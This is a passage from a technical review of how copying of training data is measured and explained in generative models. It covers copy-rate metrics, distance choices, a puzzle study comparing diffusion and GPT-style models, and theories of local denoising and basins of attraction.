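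*The Null Is the Hard Part* examined 29 generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Of these, 24 produced at most six near-copies in 500 samples. Z_U with the normal approximation flagged 10 of the 24. A relabelling test, which corrects for narrow output, still flagged seven when it used the share of generated samples whose nearest real image was a training image. Before a model starts copying training images, its samples can already be slightly closer to them than to other real images.

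The researchers then counted only samples within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. With this count, the relabelling test flagged none of the 24 and still detected all four generators that copied heavily. When the researchers planted ten near-copies among 500 samples, the test detected them in every repeat, whereas the nearest-neighbour share needed about 50 near-copies. A few copies barely change an average over all samples, so a test for copying should focus on the smallest distances.

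### Defining copies one training sample at a time

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, replace regional averages with a definition that applies to each training sample separately. Let B be a ball centred on a training sample x, meaning all points within some distance of x. Let p(B) be the probability that a true sample falls in the ball, and q(B) the probability that a generated one does. A generated sample is a copy of x if it lies in some ball around x for which

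q(B) ≥ λ p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

The constant λ sets how strongly the model must over-represent the ball, and γ keeps the ball small. For example, with λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025, a ball that contains 0.025% of the true distribution must receive at least 0.5% of the generated samples. The copy rate, which is the fraction of generated samples that are copies, is 0% for a perfect model and 100% for a model that repeats random training samples from a continuous distribution. Poor samples elsewhere cannot cancel the copies, because the definition does not average distances.

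Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 training points arranged in two half-moons. Their artificial model placed part of its output very close to 20 of these points and drew the rest from a blurred version of the true distribution. The new method detected copying when copies made up only 10% of the output, while the older test without cells missed it even at 40%. When the older test used 20 cells and only the worst cell was considered, it detected copying from 30% upwards.

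The new method requires p(B) for tiny balls, which usually contain too few samples to estimate it by counting. It instead counts the samples in a larger ball and scales the estimate down, assuming that probability falls as a fixed power of the radius. Grids and strings violate this assumption because a small enough ball around one contains only that grid or string. But when a known rule defines the data, a researcher can calculate p(B) directly.

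The definition does not require the output to depend on the training set, so a model that always produced the same typical image would count as a copier if a training image happened to be nearby. It also misses some real copying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of a model that applies a colour filter to its training images, which moves them far from the originals in pixel space.

### The ratio rule for images

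Many studies of diffusion models use a simpler rule, which Yoon, Choi and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (2023). A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest. For example, an image with distances of 2 and 10 is a copy. The ratio adjusts for how crowded the data are around the image. Gu and colleagues, who use this rule to count replicas for CIFAR-10, describe the one-third threshold as empirical and say it matches human perception.

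*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the resulting percentage does not show how many different training images the model copies. A model can score 100% whether it always repeats the same training image or repeats all of them.

The rule works only if the second-nearest training image is much farther away than the nearest. If the training set contains two almost identical photographs, a slightly noisy copy of one will be about equally close to both, so the rule will miss it. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the ratio of the two distances could not distinguish its models on CIFAR-10. Many images that were not copies had small pixel distances to several training images, so the researchers added a second check that compared features from a neural network. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and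 Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026), the second-nearest neighbour of a generated car was sometimes a deer. This made the average distances fluctuate, so the researchers had to restrict the second neighbour to the same class.

### Choosing a distance

For grids and strings, a natural choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of cells or tokens that differ. Straight-line distance can give considerably different results because, between strings of −1s and +1s, it grows with the square root of the number of differing bits. If a generated string differs from a training string in one bit, the ratio rule under straight-line distance will count it as a copy only if the second-nearest training string differs in more than nine bits. In a set of 4,096 random 36-bit strings, about eight others will be within nine bits on average, so the rule will miss almost every such near-copy. With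 Hamming distance, the second-nearest string only has to differ in more than three bits, so the rule will catch nearly all of them.

Using number codes for categories causes a related problem. If a puzzle stores shapes as the numbers 1 to 7, the straight-line distance between shapes 1 and 7 is six times the distance between shapes 1 and 2, even though the order of the codes may mean nothing.

Hamming distance fails when a model copies a sequence but shifts it. Inserting one token at the start can make every later position differ, even though the rest is a perfect copy. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, handles this case better.

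For sequences of continuous measurements, a threshold for near-copies can be based on distances within the training set. *SDFlow* (2026), which describes a time-series generator, sets it at the first percentile of the distances from each training sequence to its nearest neighbour in the training set. About 1% of new real sequences should be this close to a training sequence by chance, so the paper's copy rates of less than 1.5% are little evidence of copying.

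Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images look alike. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that pixel distance fails to detect a copyrighted cartoon character drawn in a new position. Many researchers instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image, but the choice of network can reverse the result. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports Z_U for one image model, calculated with two networks. With DINOv2, a general-purpose network, the score was +8.58, which suggests no copying. With SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, it was −8.71, which suggests heavy copying.

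Researchers can choose between distances by testing them on known copies. Pu and colleagues compared seven distances for 3D shapes with human judgements of 133 generated objects. The most accurate distance compares silhouettes from ten viewpoints. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) checked its networks with exact copies of training images and with copies altered by small rotations, flips or contrast changes.

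Measuring the distance between whole samples can miss a sample assembled from pieces of several training samples, just as exact matching can. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* acknowledges this limitation in its own search for copied images. The remedy in both cases is to compare smaller units.

### Few copies, but a clear difference inside the model

Every method so far examines a model's output. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, also examined how diffusion models respond to their training images. They trained five models, with the same architecture and number of training steps, on 100, 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images respectively. They then gave each model's denoiser an image at a fixed noise level, feeding its output back in up to 120 times. Their measure, the critical scale, is the highest noise level at which the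 result stays close to the original image. A high value means the model keeps returning to that image.

The researchers measured the critical scale for 100 training images that all five models shared and for 100 held-out images. They summarised the difference as an AUC, the probability that a random training image scores higher than a random held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

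With 500 training images or fewer, at least 52% of the generated samples were copies by the ratio rule, and the AUC was 1.00. With 10,000 or more, there were no copies, and training images scored about the same as held-out ones. At 2,000 images, only 4 of 50,000 generated samples were copies, but the AUC was 0.897. By the ratio rule, no samples were copies of held-out images at any training-set size, so even those four are unlikely to be chance matches.

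A low copy count therefore does not show that a model treats training and held-out data alike. Nor does a high AUC mean that the model's output reveals its training data, because measuring the critical scale starts from a known image, whereas ordinary generation starts from noise and may never reach that image.

The critical scale can flag many training images that never appear in a model's samples. In a further experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images from several sources to a training set of 10,000 photographs, some once and others up to 32 times, and generated 100,000 samples. They set the threshold for the critical scale so that it flagged 5% of similar images that the model had not trained on. Among the added images that never appeared in the output, it flagged 88% of the coloured handwritten digits, which looked least like the rest of the data, and 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10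 photographs. They explain that an unusual image can have its own region in which the denoiser returns to it, but that generation rarely enters this region because the image makes up so little of the training data.

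## What the abstract-puzzle experiment found

Wang and colleagues presented their puzzle study in 2024 as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They tested whether generative models can learn abstract rules from a few thousand examples per rule. Puzzles suit this test because a program can check every generated row against every rule and look up every piece in the training set.

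### The puzzles

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which a person works out the missing last picture in a three-by-three grid. In the GenRAVEN dataset, all three rows of a puzzle follow the same rule, which applies a relation to an attribute. Under "constant shape", all objects in a row have the same shape. Under "progression +1" for number, a row might have three objects in its first panel, four in its second and five in its third. Under "XOR" for shape, the third panel contains the shapes that occur in exactly one of the first two. If the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has triangles and squares, the third must have circles and squares.

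The ten relations are constant, four progressions (+1, −1, +2 and −2), addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, describe a closely related dataset that also has 40 rules. They treat number and position as a single attribute, because a row with constant positions necessarily has a constant number of objects. Together with shape, size and colour, this makes four attributes, and applying the ten relations to each gives the 40 rules.

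The models receive each puzzle as a 3 × 9 × 9 array of 243 integers, not as a picture. Each of the nine positions in a panel holds three integers, for shape (0 to 6), size (0 to 9) and colour (0 to 9), and an empty position holds −1 three times. A panel with one object in its top left corner might be (1, 4, 6) followed by eight copies of (−1, −1, −1).

To make a row, the program picks a rule, chooses values that obey it and then fills in the other attributes. If one of these other attributes also happens to follow a rule, the program resamples its values. The first two panels of a row do not determine the rule. For example, if they contain two and three objects, the third could contain four (progression +1) or five (addition), and only the other rows show which rule applies.

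For each rule, Wang and colleagues generated 1.2 million rows and combined them at random, three at a time, into 400,000 puzzles. For most experiments they trained on 4,000 puzzles per rule. They left five rules out of training to see whether a model that had learned "constant" for some attributes would apply it to another. The remaining 35 rules give 140,000 training puzzles, which contain 420,000 rows and 1.26 million panels.

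Wang and colleagues do not say whether the control set includes the five held-out rules. It has as many puzzles per rule as the training set, so if it includes those rules, it is a seventh larger, which would raise the control rates slightly.

### The models

The study covers three kinds of diffusion model. EDM uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring positions first. DiT uses a transformer, in which each position can use information from every other from the start. SiT has the same network as DiT but learns the direction to move each point on its way from noise to data. The autoregressive models are GPT-2, also a transformer, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the sequence.

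GPT-2, Mamba and the main versions of DiT and SiT all represent each of the 81 positions as one token. But the two models for which Wang and colleagues give detailed copying results differ in size. DiT-S has 12 layers of 384 units each, and GPT2-M has 24 layers of 768 units each.

### How much each model copied

The table gives the memorisation rate for each kind of unit.

| Unit | DiT-S (diffusion) | GPT2-M (autoregressive) |
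|---|---|---|
| Whole puzzle | 0 | 4.1% |
| Row | 0 | 14.9% |
| Row, one attribute only | 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.2% | plotted only |
| Panel | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Panel, one attribute only | over 70% | plotted only |

The zeros for DiT-S cover 800,000 puzzles that Wang and colleagues generated during training. In an earlier conference paper, *Do diffusion models generalize on abstract rules for reasoning?*, the same researchers (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024) also found no copied row in 200,000 puzzles from a DiT-S model, although 32% of its panels matched the training set.

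Simple panels recur by chance, so a match rate of one third does not necessarily indicate heavy copying. A one-object panel can take 9 × 7 × 10 × 10 = 6,300 forms, few enough for a training set of 1.26 million panels to contain many of them. Two-object panels have 17.6 million possible forms, and three-object panels about 29 billion. Matches are far more likely when attributes are compared one at a time. If only shape counts, a one-object panel has 63 forms and a two-object panel 1,764.

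For rows, however, zero copies is the expected result. Three one-object panels can combine in about 250 billion ways, most of which are valid under the rule "constant number", so a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would almost never repeat one of the 420,000 training rows.

Comparison with the control set confirms that most panel matches occur by chance. For DiT-S, the match rates for the training and control sets are nearly the same at every level, so Wang and colleagues call the overlap benign. They report similar results for the other diffusion models. The panel rate also rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed level, as expected if the model soon learned what panels look like and did not go on to memorise particular ones.

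This comparison is less sensitive for panels than for rows. Wang and colleagues plot the control rates as curves without figures, so a reader can only judge the gap by eye. By the formula from the section on control sets, the gap is λ(1 − c), where λ is the copying rate and c is the share of training panels that also occur in the control set. If a model copied 5% of its panels, the gap would be only 3.3 percentage points with c at about 34%, and 1.5 points for single-attribute panels with c at 70%. The curves rule out heavy copying of panels by DiT-S, but a small amount would be hard to see.

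For GPT2-M, the training and control rates rose together at first, then diverged at about step 250,000 of one million. From then on, the model matched its training set more often than the control set. Each step used 64 puzzles, so by step 250,000 the model had seen each training puzzle about 114 times.

### What GPT2-M copied

The copying figures for puzzles and rows overlap, because each copied puzzle also contains three copied rows. At the reported rates, 1,000 puzzles from GPT2-M, with 3,000 rows in total, would include 41 copied puzzles and 447 copied rows. The 41 copied puzzles account for 123 of those rows. The other 324 are in the 959 new puzzles and make up about 11% of the rows in those puzzles.

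So nearly three quarters of the copied rows appear in puzzles that are new as a whole. GPT2-M recombines pieces of its training data, as DiT-S does, but it also reuses whole rows of three panels. About 34% of the new puzzles contain a copied row if none has more than one, or 11% if copied rows always come in threes. Some puzzles with three copied rows could be training puzzles with their rows in a different order.

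The 4.1% of whole copies is the clearest sign of memorisation in the study. The program combined rows at random, so only a row's rule helps to predict which rows accompany it. Suppose a model had memorised every training row but chose at random among the 12,000 that follow the right rule. After producing the first row of a training puzzle, it would continue with that puzzle's second row only once in 12,000 attempts. To reproduce whole puzzles as often as it does, GPT2-M must have stored which rows appeared together.

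GPT2-M's panels matched the training set less often than those of DiT-S, at 26.8%, but this does not make it the more original model. Copied rows account for 14.9 of those percentage points. In GPT2-M's other rows, only 14% of panels match, compared with 34% for DiT-S. Simple panels recur by chance, so a rate this low suggests that GPT2-M makes more panels that are unusual or faulty.

GPT2-M's design may contribute to this. The model splits its final output for each position into three parts and uses them to predict shape, size and colour separately. Given the earlier positions, the three draws are therefore independent, like tokens that a masked diffusion model fills in during the same step. If a position is equally likely to be empty or occupied, all three draws will agree on whether it is empty only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they produce an impossible object, such as one with a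 shape but no colour. These impossible objects reduce exact matches as well as valid output, which makes the model's copying of rows more notable.

### Generating and completing puzzles

Wang and colleagues used two tests of whether the models had learned the rules. In the first, a model generated a whole puzzle from scratch, and a program checked whether any one rule applied to all three rows. SiT-S, the best diffusion model, passed 70.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for GPT2-M, the best autoregressive model. DiT-S reached 55.1% in the earlier paper, which also reports that puzzles with random attribute values pass by chance only 0.03% of the time, although 16.9% of single random rows follow some rule.

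DiT-S generated consistent puzzles more often than GPT2-S, although both models have the same number of layers, units and attention heads. The advantage of diffusion in this test therefore does not depend on model size.

Copying explains only a small part of GPT2-M's success. All three rows are valid in 34.6% of its puzzles, and whole copies of training puzzles, which are always consistent, account for at most 4.1 of those percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of GPT2-M's valid rows are repeated training rows and that this shows a "lack of understanding" of the rules. Their figures support a milder conclusion. At least 34.6% of all its rows must be valid and 14.9% are copies, so copies make up at most 43% of the valid rows, and more than half of the valid rows are new.

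In the second test, a model received the first eight panels of a puzzle it had not trained on and had to supply the ninth. The test used 50 puzzles for each of the 40 rules. GPT2-M did best, with 62.4% correct. Random completions are right 2.2% of the time for the trained rules and 3.5% for the held-out ones. The third row of each test puzzle was new, so the model could not succeed by reproducing the end of a memorised row. It had memorised examples but had also learned a good deal about the rules.

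An autoregressive model completes a puzzle by taking the first eight panels as context and continuing from them. A diffusion model needs a special procedure, and its accuracy depends heavily on which one is used. Repaint, a common method for filling in missing parts of photographs, holds the known values fixed and denoises only the rest. With Repaint, DiT-S completed 26.1% of puzzles correctly. The twisted diffusion sampler keeps many candidate solutions and gives more weight to those that fit the known panels. With enough candidates, it approaches the model's true conditional distribution. The same model completed 45.2% of puzzles correctly with this sampler.

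GPT2-M's two scores can be reconciled. A consistent puzzle needs a suitable last panel in each of its three rows. If each panel is suitable 62.4% of the time, all three will be suitable 24% of the time. The first row is easier because any rule will do, and counting only the other two rows gives 39%. The actual score of 34.6% lies between these two figures.

The same calculation does not explain the DiT-S result. Three successes at 45.2% each would give only 9%, compared with the 55.1% that the earlier paper reports for generation. The twisted sampler may still be missing some of what the model learned. The completion test also covers all 40 rules equally, whereas free generation can produce rules that are easier for the model more often. Still, models tended to be better at completing the rules they generated more often, with a correlation across rules of 0.84 for DiT-S and 0.59 for GPT2-M.

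Neither kind of model generalised far beyond the rules it was trained on. After training, none generated a puzzle in which all three rows followed a held-out rule, although some single rows did. In the earlier paper, DiT-S completed 8.2% of puzzles with held-out rules, compared with 28.7% of those with trained rules. Early in training, it also generated rows with held-out rules about as often as rows with trained rules, then less often as training went on. The models that did not copy rows therefore generalised rather narrowly, mainly to new examples of familiar rules.

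### The effect of dataset size

Wang and colleagues also trained models on 400, 40,000 and 400,000 puzzles per rule. The diffusion models failed both tests when trained on 400. Both scores improved with more data, and they improved more for larger networks.

GPT-2 also failed at completion with 400 puzzles per rule and improved with more data before levelling off. But its ability to generate consistent puzzles fell sharply as the dataset grew, and it fell faster in the smaller GPT-2 model than in the larger one. Wang and colleagues do not explain this result.

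Copying would explain the pattern. A model that repeats training puzzles without learning any rule will generate consistent puzzles but fail to complete new ones, as GPT-2 did with the smallest dataset. The amount of repetition also fits this explanation. If training lasted a million steps in every case, GPT-2 was trained on each puzzle about 4,600 times in the smallest dataset and fewer than five times in the largest. With 4,000 puzzles per rule, excess copying began after about 114 repetitions.

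The study gives copying rates for only one dataset size, so this remains a conjecture. One could test it by counting copies at every size and measuring consistency among the new puzzles alone. If copying is the cause, the decline should largely disappear. Without that test, GPT-2's high consistency on small datasets is poor evidence that it learned the rules from them.

### How far the comparison holds

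DiT-S copied no rows in 800,000 puzzles, but these came from many stages of training, including early ones at which no model would have memorised anything. The total therefore makes the result look more precise than it is. If only 2,048 of the puzzles came from the final model, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.15% on its rate of whole copies, as calculated earlier, rather than the roughly 0.0004% that would apply if all 800,000 did. The 0.15% limit is still far below GPT2-M's rate of 4.1%.

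Rounding could also hide copies made by DiT-S. A copied row counts only if all 81 of its values round to the right integers. If each value had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 56% of copied rows would be missed. However, rounding errors cannot plausibly explain why no copied rows were detected. Since 34% of DiT-S's panels match a training panel exactly, at least that many must be free of such errors. If errors occur independently across panels, about 4% of copied rows would have none (0.34³). A diffusion model that copied rows as often as GPT2-M does would then produce about 36 exact matches in every 2,048 puzzles.

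Altered copies of training rows are harder to rule out. If a model copied a training row but changed the colour of one object, the copy would not appear in the counts of whole rows, though it might raise the single-attribute rates for shape and size. For DiT-S, those rates were close to the control rates, which is evidence against frequent near-copies of this type. It is weaker evidence against copies in which an object has moved, because a move changes all three attributes. Measuring distances to the nearest training row would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues did not do so.

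A sampling temperature below the study's 1.0 would probably have raised GPT2-M's copying rates. When Merrill and colleagues lowered a large language model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, the share of new ten-token sequences in its output fell from 93% to 71%. The puzzle study's main text also gives a temperature of 1.0 for completion, but its appendix describes greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely value. If the appendix is right, the model scored 62.4% on completion with greedy sampling and 34.6% on generation with random sampling.

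The most serious problem is that the copying comparison pairs a small diffusion model with a large autoregressive one. In the later study by Wang, Finn and Liu, a DiT with the dimensions of DiT-S had about 32.5 million parameters, and a 12-layer GPT as wide as GPT2-M had about 86 million. GPT2-M has twice as many layers, so it should have roughly 170 million, or five times as many as DiT-S. Larger models tend to copy more. At each point in a generated text, Merrill and colleagues measured how many of the most recent tokens also occurred together in the training data. The average rose from 4.2 tokens for a model with 70 million parameters to 6.2 for one with 12 billion.

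GPT2-S would have been a fairer comparison for DiT-S, as it was in the generation test, but Wang and colleagues do not report its copying rates. They also do not give the batch size for DiT-S, so readers cannot tell how often it saw each puzzle or whether longer training would have led it to copy.

Their puzzle results alone therefore can't show how much of the difference in copying is due to the type of model. The later study offers better evidence. In it, Wang, Finn and Liu trained a DiT and a GPT with the same number of layers and the same width on 4,096 parity strings. Once the GPT began to copy, its share of copied strings rose to 100% within a few thousand steps, while the DiT's was still rising after 800,000. So size probably doesn't fully explain the contrast in the puzzles. But the DiT did eventually copy whole strings, so the fact that DiT-S copied no rows may not apply to diffusion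 models in general.

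## Why diffusion models reuse parts of training samples

In the puzzle study, 34% of the panels from DiT-S matched a training panel, but none of its rows matched a training row. A denoiser that fitted the training data perfectly would have copied whole puzzles, so DiT-S must have learned something else. One possible explanation is coverage, meaning that small pieces have so few valid forms that even a model that generalised perfectly would repeat them. Another is local denoising, where the model restores each part of a sample from its surroundings, so it can follow different training samples in different places. How training samples attract nearby points may also matter, because this changes during training.

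These explanations lead to different predictions. If coverage alone explains the reuse, generated samples should share as many pieces of every size with a control set as with the training set. If the model denoises large patches locally, matches with the training set should exceed matches with the control set only for pieces up to the size of a patch, and some samples should break rules that link distant parts. If training samples increasingly attract the points around them, generated samples should move closer to training samples before exact copies become common.

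### How much coverage explains

The comparison with the control set suggests that coverage accounts for almost all of the panel matches. This explains the match rate but not how the model builds a puzzle, for which the unmatched panels are better evidence. DiT-S followed a single rule in all three rows of about 55% of its puzzles, so at least 55% of its panels belonged to valid rows. Since only 34% of its panels matched a training panel, more than a fifth must have been both new and part of a valid row, which a model that only rearranged training panels could not produce.

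The parity experiments do not establish that diffusion models make new strings by recombining memorised groups. Wang, Finn and Liu draw that conclusion because, for groups of up to 12 bits, most of the valid groups their models generated also occurred in the training set. But 4,096 training strings contain nearly every valid group of that size, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would give the same result. Groups of 18 bits could distinguish the two explanations, because only 6% of a perfect model's groups would occur in the training set. However, none of the diffusion models learned the rule for groups of nine bits or more.

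### Denoising one patch at a time

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the formula for the optimal denoiser but restrict what each pixel can see. Pixel j sees only its neighbourhood, Ωⱼ. In the notation used earlier, the best possible prediction for that pixel becomes

Dⱼ(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖x[Ωⱼ] − xᵢ[Ωⱼ]‖² / 2σ²)

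Here xᵢⱼ is pixel j of training sample i, and x[Ωⱼ] is the part of x inside the neighbourhood of pixel j. The weights for each pixel add up to 1. The only change is that each pixel now has its own set of weights, which depend on how well each training sample matches x around that pixel.

Suppose the training set contains two strings, (−1, −1, −1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1, +1), and the noisy point is (0.5, 0.3, −0.4, −0.6) with σ = 0.5. The ordinary optimal denoiser uses the whole point, which is slightly closer to the negative string, and predicts −0.66 in all four positions. If the prediction at each position instead depends only on the half containing that position, it is about +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half. Generation will then end at (+1, +1, −1, −1), a mosaic of the two training strings that is not itself in the training set.

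With N training samples and P non-overlapping patches, each patch can follow any of the N samples, so up to Nᴾ mosaics are possible. For 4,096 parity strings divided into 12 patches of three bits, this gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of sources. Most of these combinations produce duplicate strings, because each patch has only four valid patterns.

The distinct mosaics are exactly the 16.8 million valid strings. A patchwise denoiser whose patches lined up with the groups would therefore always follow the parity rule, even though its only information about parity is in the examples. If the patches were shifted by one bit, each group would combine bits from two unrelated sources and break the rule half the time. Local denoising can therefore explain samples that are both new and valid only when the bits each rule constrains fit inside a patch.

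In a real image model, the patches overlap because every pixel is the centre of its own neighbourhood. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if generation converges, each pixel takes the central value of the training patch that best matches the pixel's neighbourhood. Neighbouring pixels must be compatible, which reduces the number of possible mosaics.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of three by three pixels. An image is a possible result if every pixel matches the majority colour of its neighbourhood. A single black pixel on a white background fails this test because the other eight pixels in its neighbourhood are white. Stripes two or more pixels wide pass. On a six-by-six grid whose edges wrap around, vertical stripes alone give 18 new images.

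Kamb and Ganguli also consider networks that treat all positions alike, as convolutional networks roughly do. These networks can place a training patch anywhere in the new image, so a count that requires pieces to match in the same position would miss this reuse.

To test the theory, they first adjusted the formula's patch size at each noise level to suit the trained convolutional networks. They then gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. On four datasets of small images, the formula accounted for a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in pixel values for the best-predicted network. The formula for the unrestricted optimal denoiser did far worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025) likewise found that combining local denoisers imitates trained networks more closely than previous methods.

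The trained networks used large neighbourhoods at high noise and small ones, less than about five pixels wide, towards the end. The small neighbourhoods explain why both the networks and the formula sometimes generated trousers with three legs, a familiar fault. Late in generation, each pixel depends only on the pixels near it, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there already are elsewhere.

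### Local behaviour in networks with attention

DiT-S is a transformer, so convolution cannot explain its behaviour. Attention lets a transformer use every position from the start, but the model may still learn to rely mainly on nearby values.

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan et al., 2025) argues that this local behaviour comes from the images themselves. Nearby pixels in photographs are much more strongly correlated than distant ones. The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, therefore gives most weight to nearby pixels, and the pattern of its weights predicts which pixels a trained network uses.

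This argument applies less well to rule-based data. In a parity group of three or more bits, no two bits are correlated, so the best linear denoiser would treat each bit separately and could never learn the rule. The diffusion transformers of Wang, Finn and Liu did learn it for small groups, so they used more than pairwise correlations. In the puzzles, by contrast, distant parts of a sample are correlated. Under a rule such as "constant shape", objects in different panels of a row have the same shape, so the model can denoise one panel better by using the others.

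Hunt and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by comparing patchwise denoisers with diffusion transformers and with convolutional networks that included attention. Early in training, the patchwise formula accounted for a median of about 85% to 93% of the variation in these models' images. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. Kamb and Ganguli found a lower figure, 77%, for an attention network that others had fully trained on CIFAR-10, while the unrestricted optimal denoiser accounted for 48%. In many cases, the network seemed to turn the patchwork into a coherent object. According to Wang, Finn and Liu, *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (2025), by Finn, Keller and colleagues, provides similar evidence that a final attention layer makes distant regions consistent with each other.

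Hunt and colleagues also show that patchwise denoising copies a patch from a single training sample once the noisy patch carries more information about the original sample than the logarithm of the number of training samples. With less information, the patch fits many training samples, and the denoiser averages over them.

Identifying one of the 4,096 parity strings in the training set takes 12 bits of information. Each group of three carries two bits, so without noise a patch needs about six groups, or half of the string, to identify one. A patch of five groups has 1,024 valid patterns, and each occurs in about four training strings. A patch of seven groups has 16,384 valid patterns, and most of those that occur in the training set occur in only one string.

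Patchwise denoising can be benign. If the patches are small enough, a control set contains much the same patches as the training set, and a model trained on either would generate much the same samples. Hunt and colleagues observed this early in training, when networks trained on separate sets of images produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

A purely local explanation does not fit the puzzles, however. If each cell's prediction depended only on its own panel, every finished panel would copy a training panel, but two-thirds of the panels from DiT-S matched none. Panels denoised separately would also rarely follow the same rule in all three rows. Patches that shrink during generation, as in the image models, might avoid both problems, because large patches at high noise could determine the rule and smaller ones could then fill in the objects. Measuring how strongly each cell's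 prediction depends on distant cells at every noise level would test this.

### How training samples come to attract their neighbours

A different approach is to examine where a trained denoiser sends each noisy point. The points it sends to a particular string form that string's basin of attraction. Wang, Finn and Liu mapped some of these basins for a diffusion transformer trained on parity strings with groups of three bits.

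The analysis uses four strings that form a square. String a was in the training set. String b was valid but not in the training set, and differed from a in two bits of the same group. Strings c and d were invalid, and each differed from both a and b in one bit. Because every bit is −1 or +1, changing one bit moves a string by a distance of 2, and changing two moves it by 2√2, or about 2.8.

Early in training, the four basins were about equal in size. The model had learned that every value should be −1 or +1, but not the parity rule. When it learned the rule, the basins of a and b suddenly expanded, while those of c and d shrank. The basins of a and b remained equal to each other, so the training string a had no advantage over its valid neighbour b at this stage. Much later, as copying began, the basin of a spread into that of b, so the denoiser moved some points towards a even though they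 were closer to b.

The researchers also measured the denoising loss at different noise levels. Training strings and valid held-out strings had the same loss until shortly before copying began. The loss then became lower for the training strings, but only at noise levels between about 0.2 and 2. The distances between strings explain this range. The table gives the chance that noise moves a string closer to one particular neighbour than to its original position.

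| Noise level σ | Closer to a given invalid neighbour (one bit changed) | Closer to a given valid neighbour (two bits changed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00003% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% |

At σ = 0.2, the nearest string is almost always the right answer, so rounding each value is enough and memorising the training set brings no benefit. When σ is between 0.5 and 1, the noisy point often lies near several valid strings. A model that has memorised the training set can then choose the one it trained on, which improves its results on training strings but worsens them on held-out ones.

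At high noise, even a model with a perfect memory cannot identify the training string behind a noisy one. Under Hunt and colleagues' criterion, identifying one of 4,096 strings takes 12 bits of information, or a third of a bit per position. Assuming independent positions, the noisy string carries this much only when σ is below about 1.3. The theory describes a sharp boundary for very long samples, so a more gradual change is unsurprising for strings of 36 bits. In the experiment, the gap between the two losses first opened at noise levels of 0.5 to 1, then spread to lower and higher levels. Wang, Finn and Liu suggest that it spreads because one network handles all noise levels.

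The growing basins affect new samples as well as copies. The researchers used the same starting noises throughout training, so they could follow how the output from each one changed. Late in training, the outputs moved closer to their nearest training strings, even when the outputs were valid and new. This began before the rate of exact copying had risen noticeably, so a count of exact matches would miss the basins' first effects.

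Growing basins can also cause errors. A point moving towards a training string may pass near an invalid string. At low noise, every combination of −1s and +1s still has a basin, so the point can get stuck in the invalid string's basin. This would explain why slightly more strings broke the rule as copying increased.

The maps cover only a few points in a space with 36 dimensions. They describe how the model's behaviour changes but do not explain why the network at first treats training strings and other valid strings alike. They also concern whole strings. A larger basin around a training string turns its close neighbours into copies, but this does not show whether the model is more likely to generate particular pieces of training strings.

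### Structural memorisation

Image models show a similar gap between training and held-out data. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) uses the term "structural memorisation" for a systematic difference in how a model treats the two, whether or not any generated sample is a copy. The term does not refer to copying structures or parts.

Their main measure is the relative difference in denoising error,

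G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

where L_train and L_val are the average errors on training and held-out images at noise level σ. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the difference was greatest at intermediate noise levels. It grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. It also grew when the researchers divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and told the model which class to generate, perhaps because each class then contained fewer images.

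To explain the effect, Kaiser and Kollmann place training and held-out points alternately around a circle and study a denoiser with a built-in error of size δ:

D_δ(x, σ) = [δ²x + σ²D*(x, σ̃)] / σ̃², with σ̃² = σ² + δ²

This denoiser blends the noisy input x with the optimal prediction for a higher noise level. When σ is much smaller than δ, it returns the input almost unchanged. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, the optimal denoiser moves x = 0.5 almost all the way to 1 when σ = 0.1. This denoiser, with δ = 0.3, moves it only to 0.55, so a point between the training points can stay there. Reducing δ restores the sharp pull towards the training points and increases the gap between training and held-out error. Placing the training points closer together has the opposite effect.

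The researchers also looked at partly generated ImageNet images. At each stage, they used features from the DINOv2 network to compare the model's prediction of the finished image with real images of the same class. The predictions were more similar to training images than to held-out ones. With longer training and larger models, they became more similar to both, but the gap widened.

This kind of shift could come from copied details, near-copies or a general resemblance to the training set. To find out whether a model reuses particular pieces, researchers need data with identifiable pieces.

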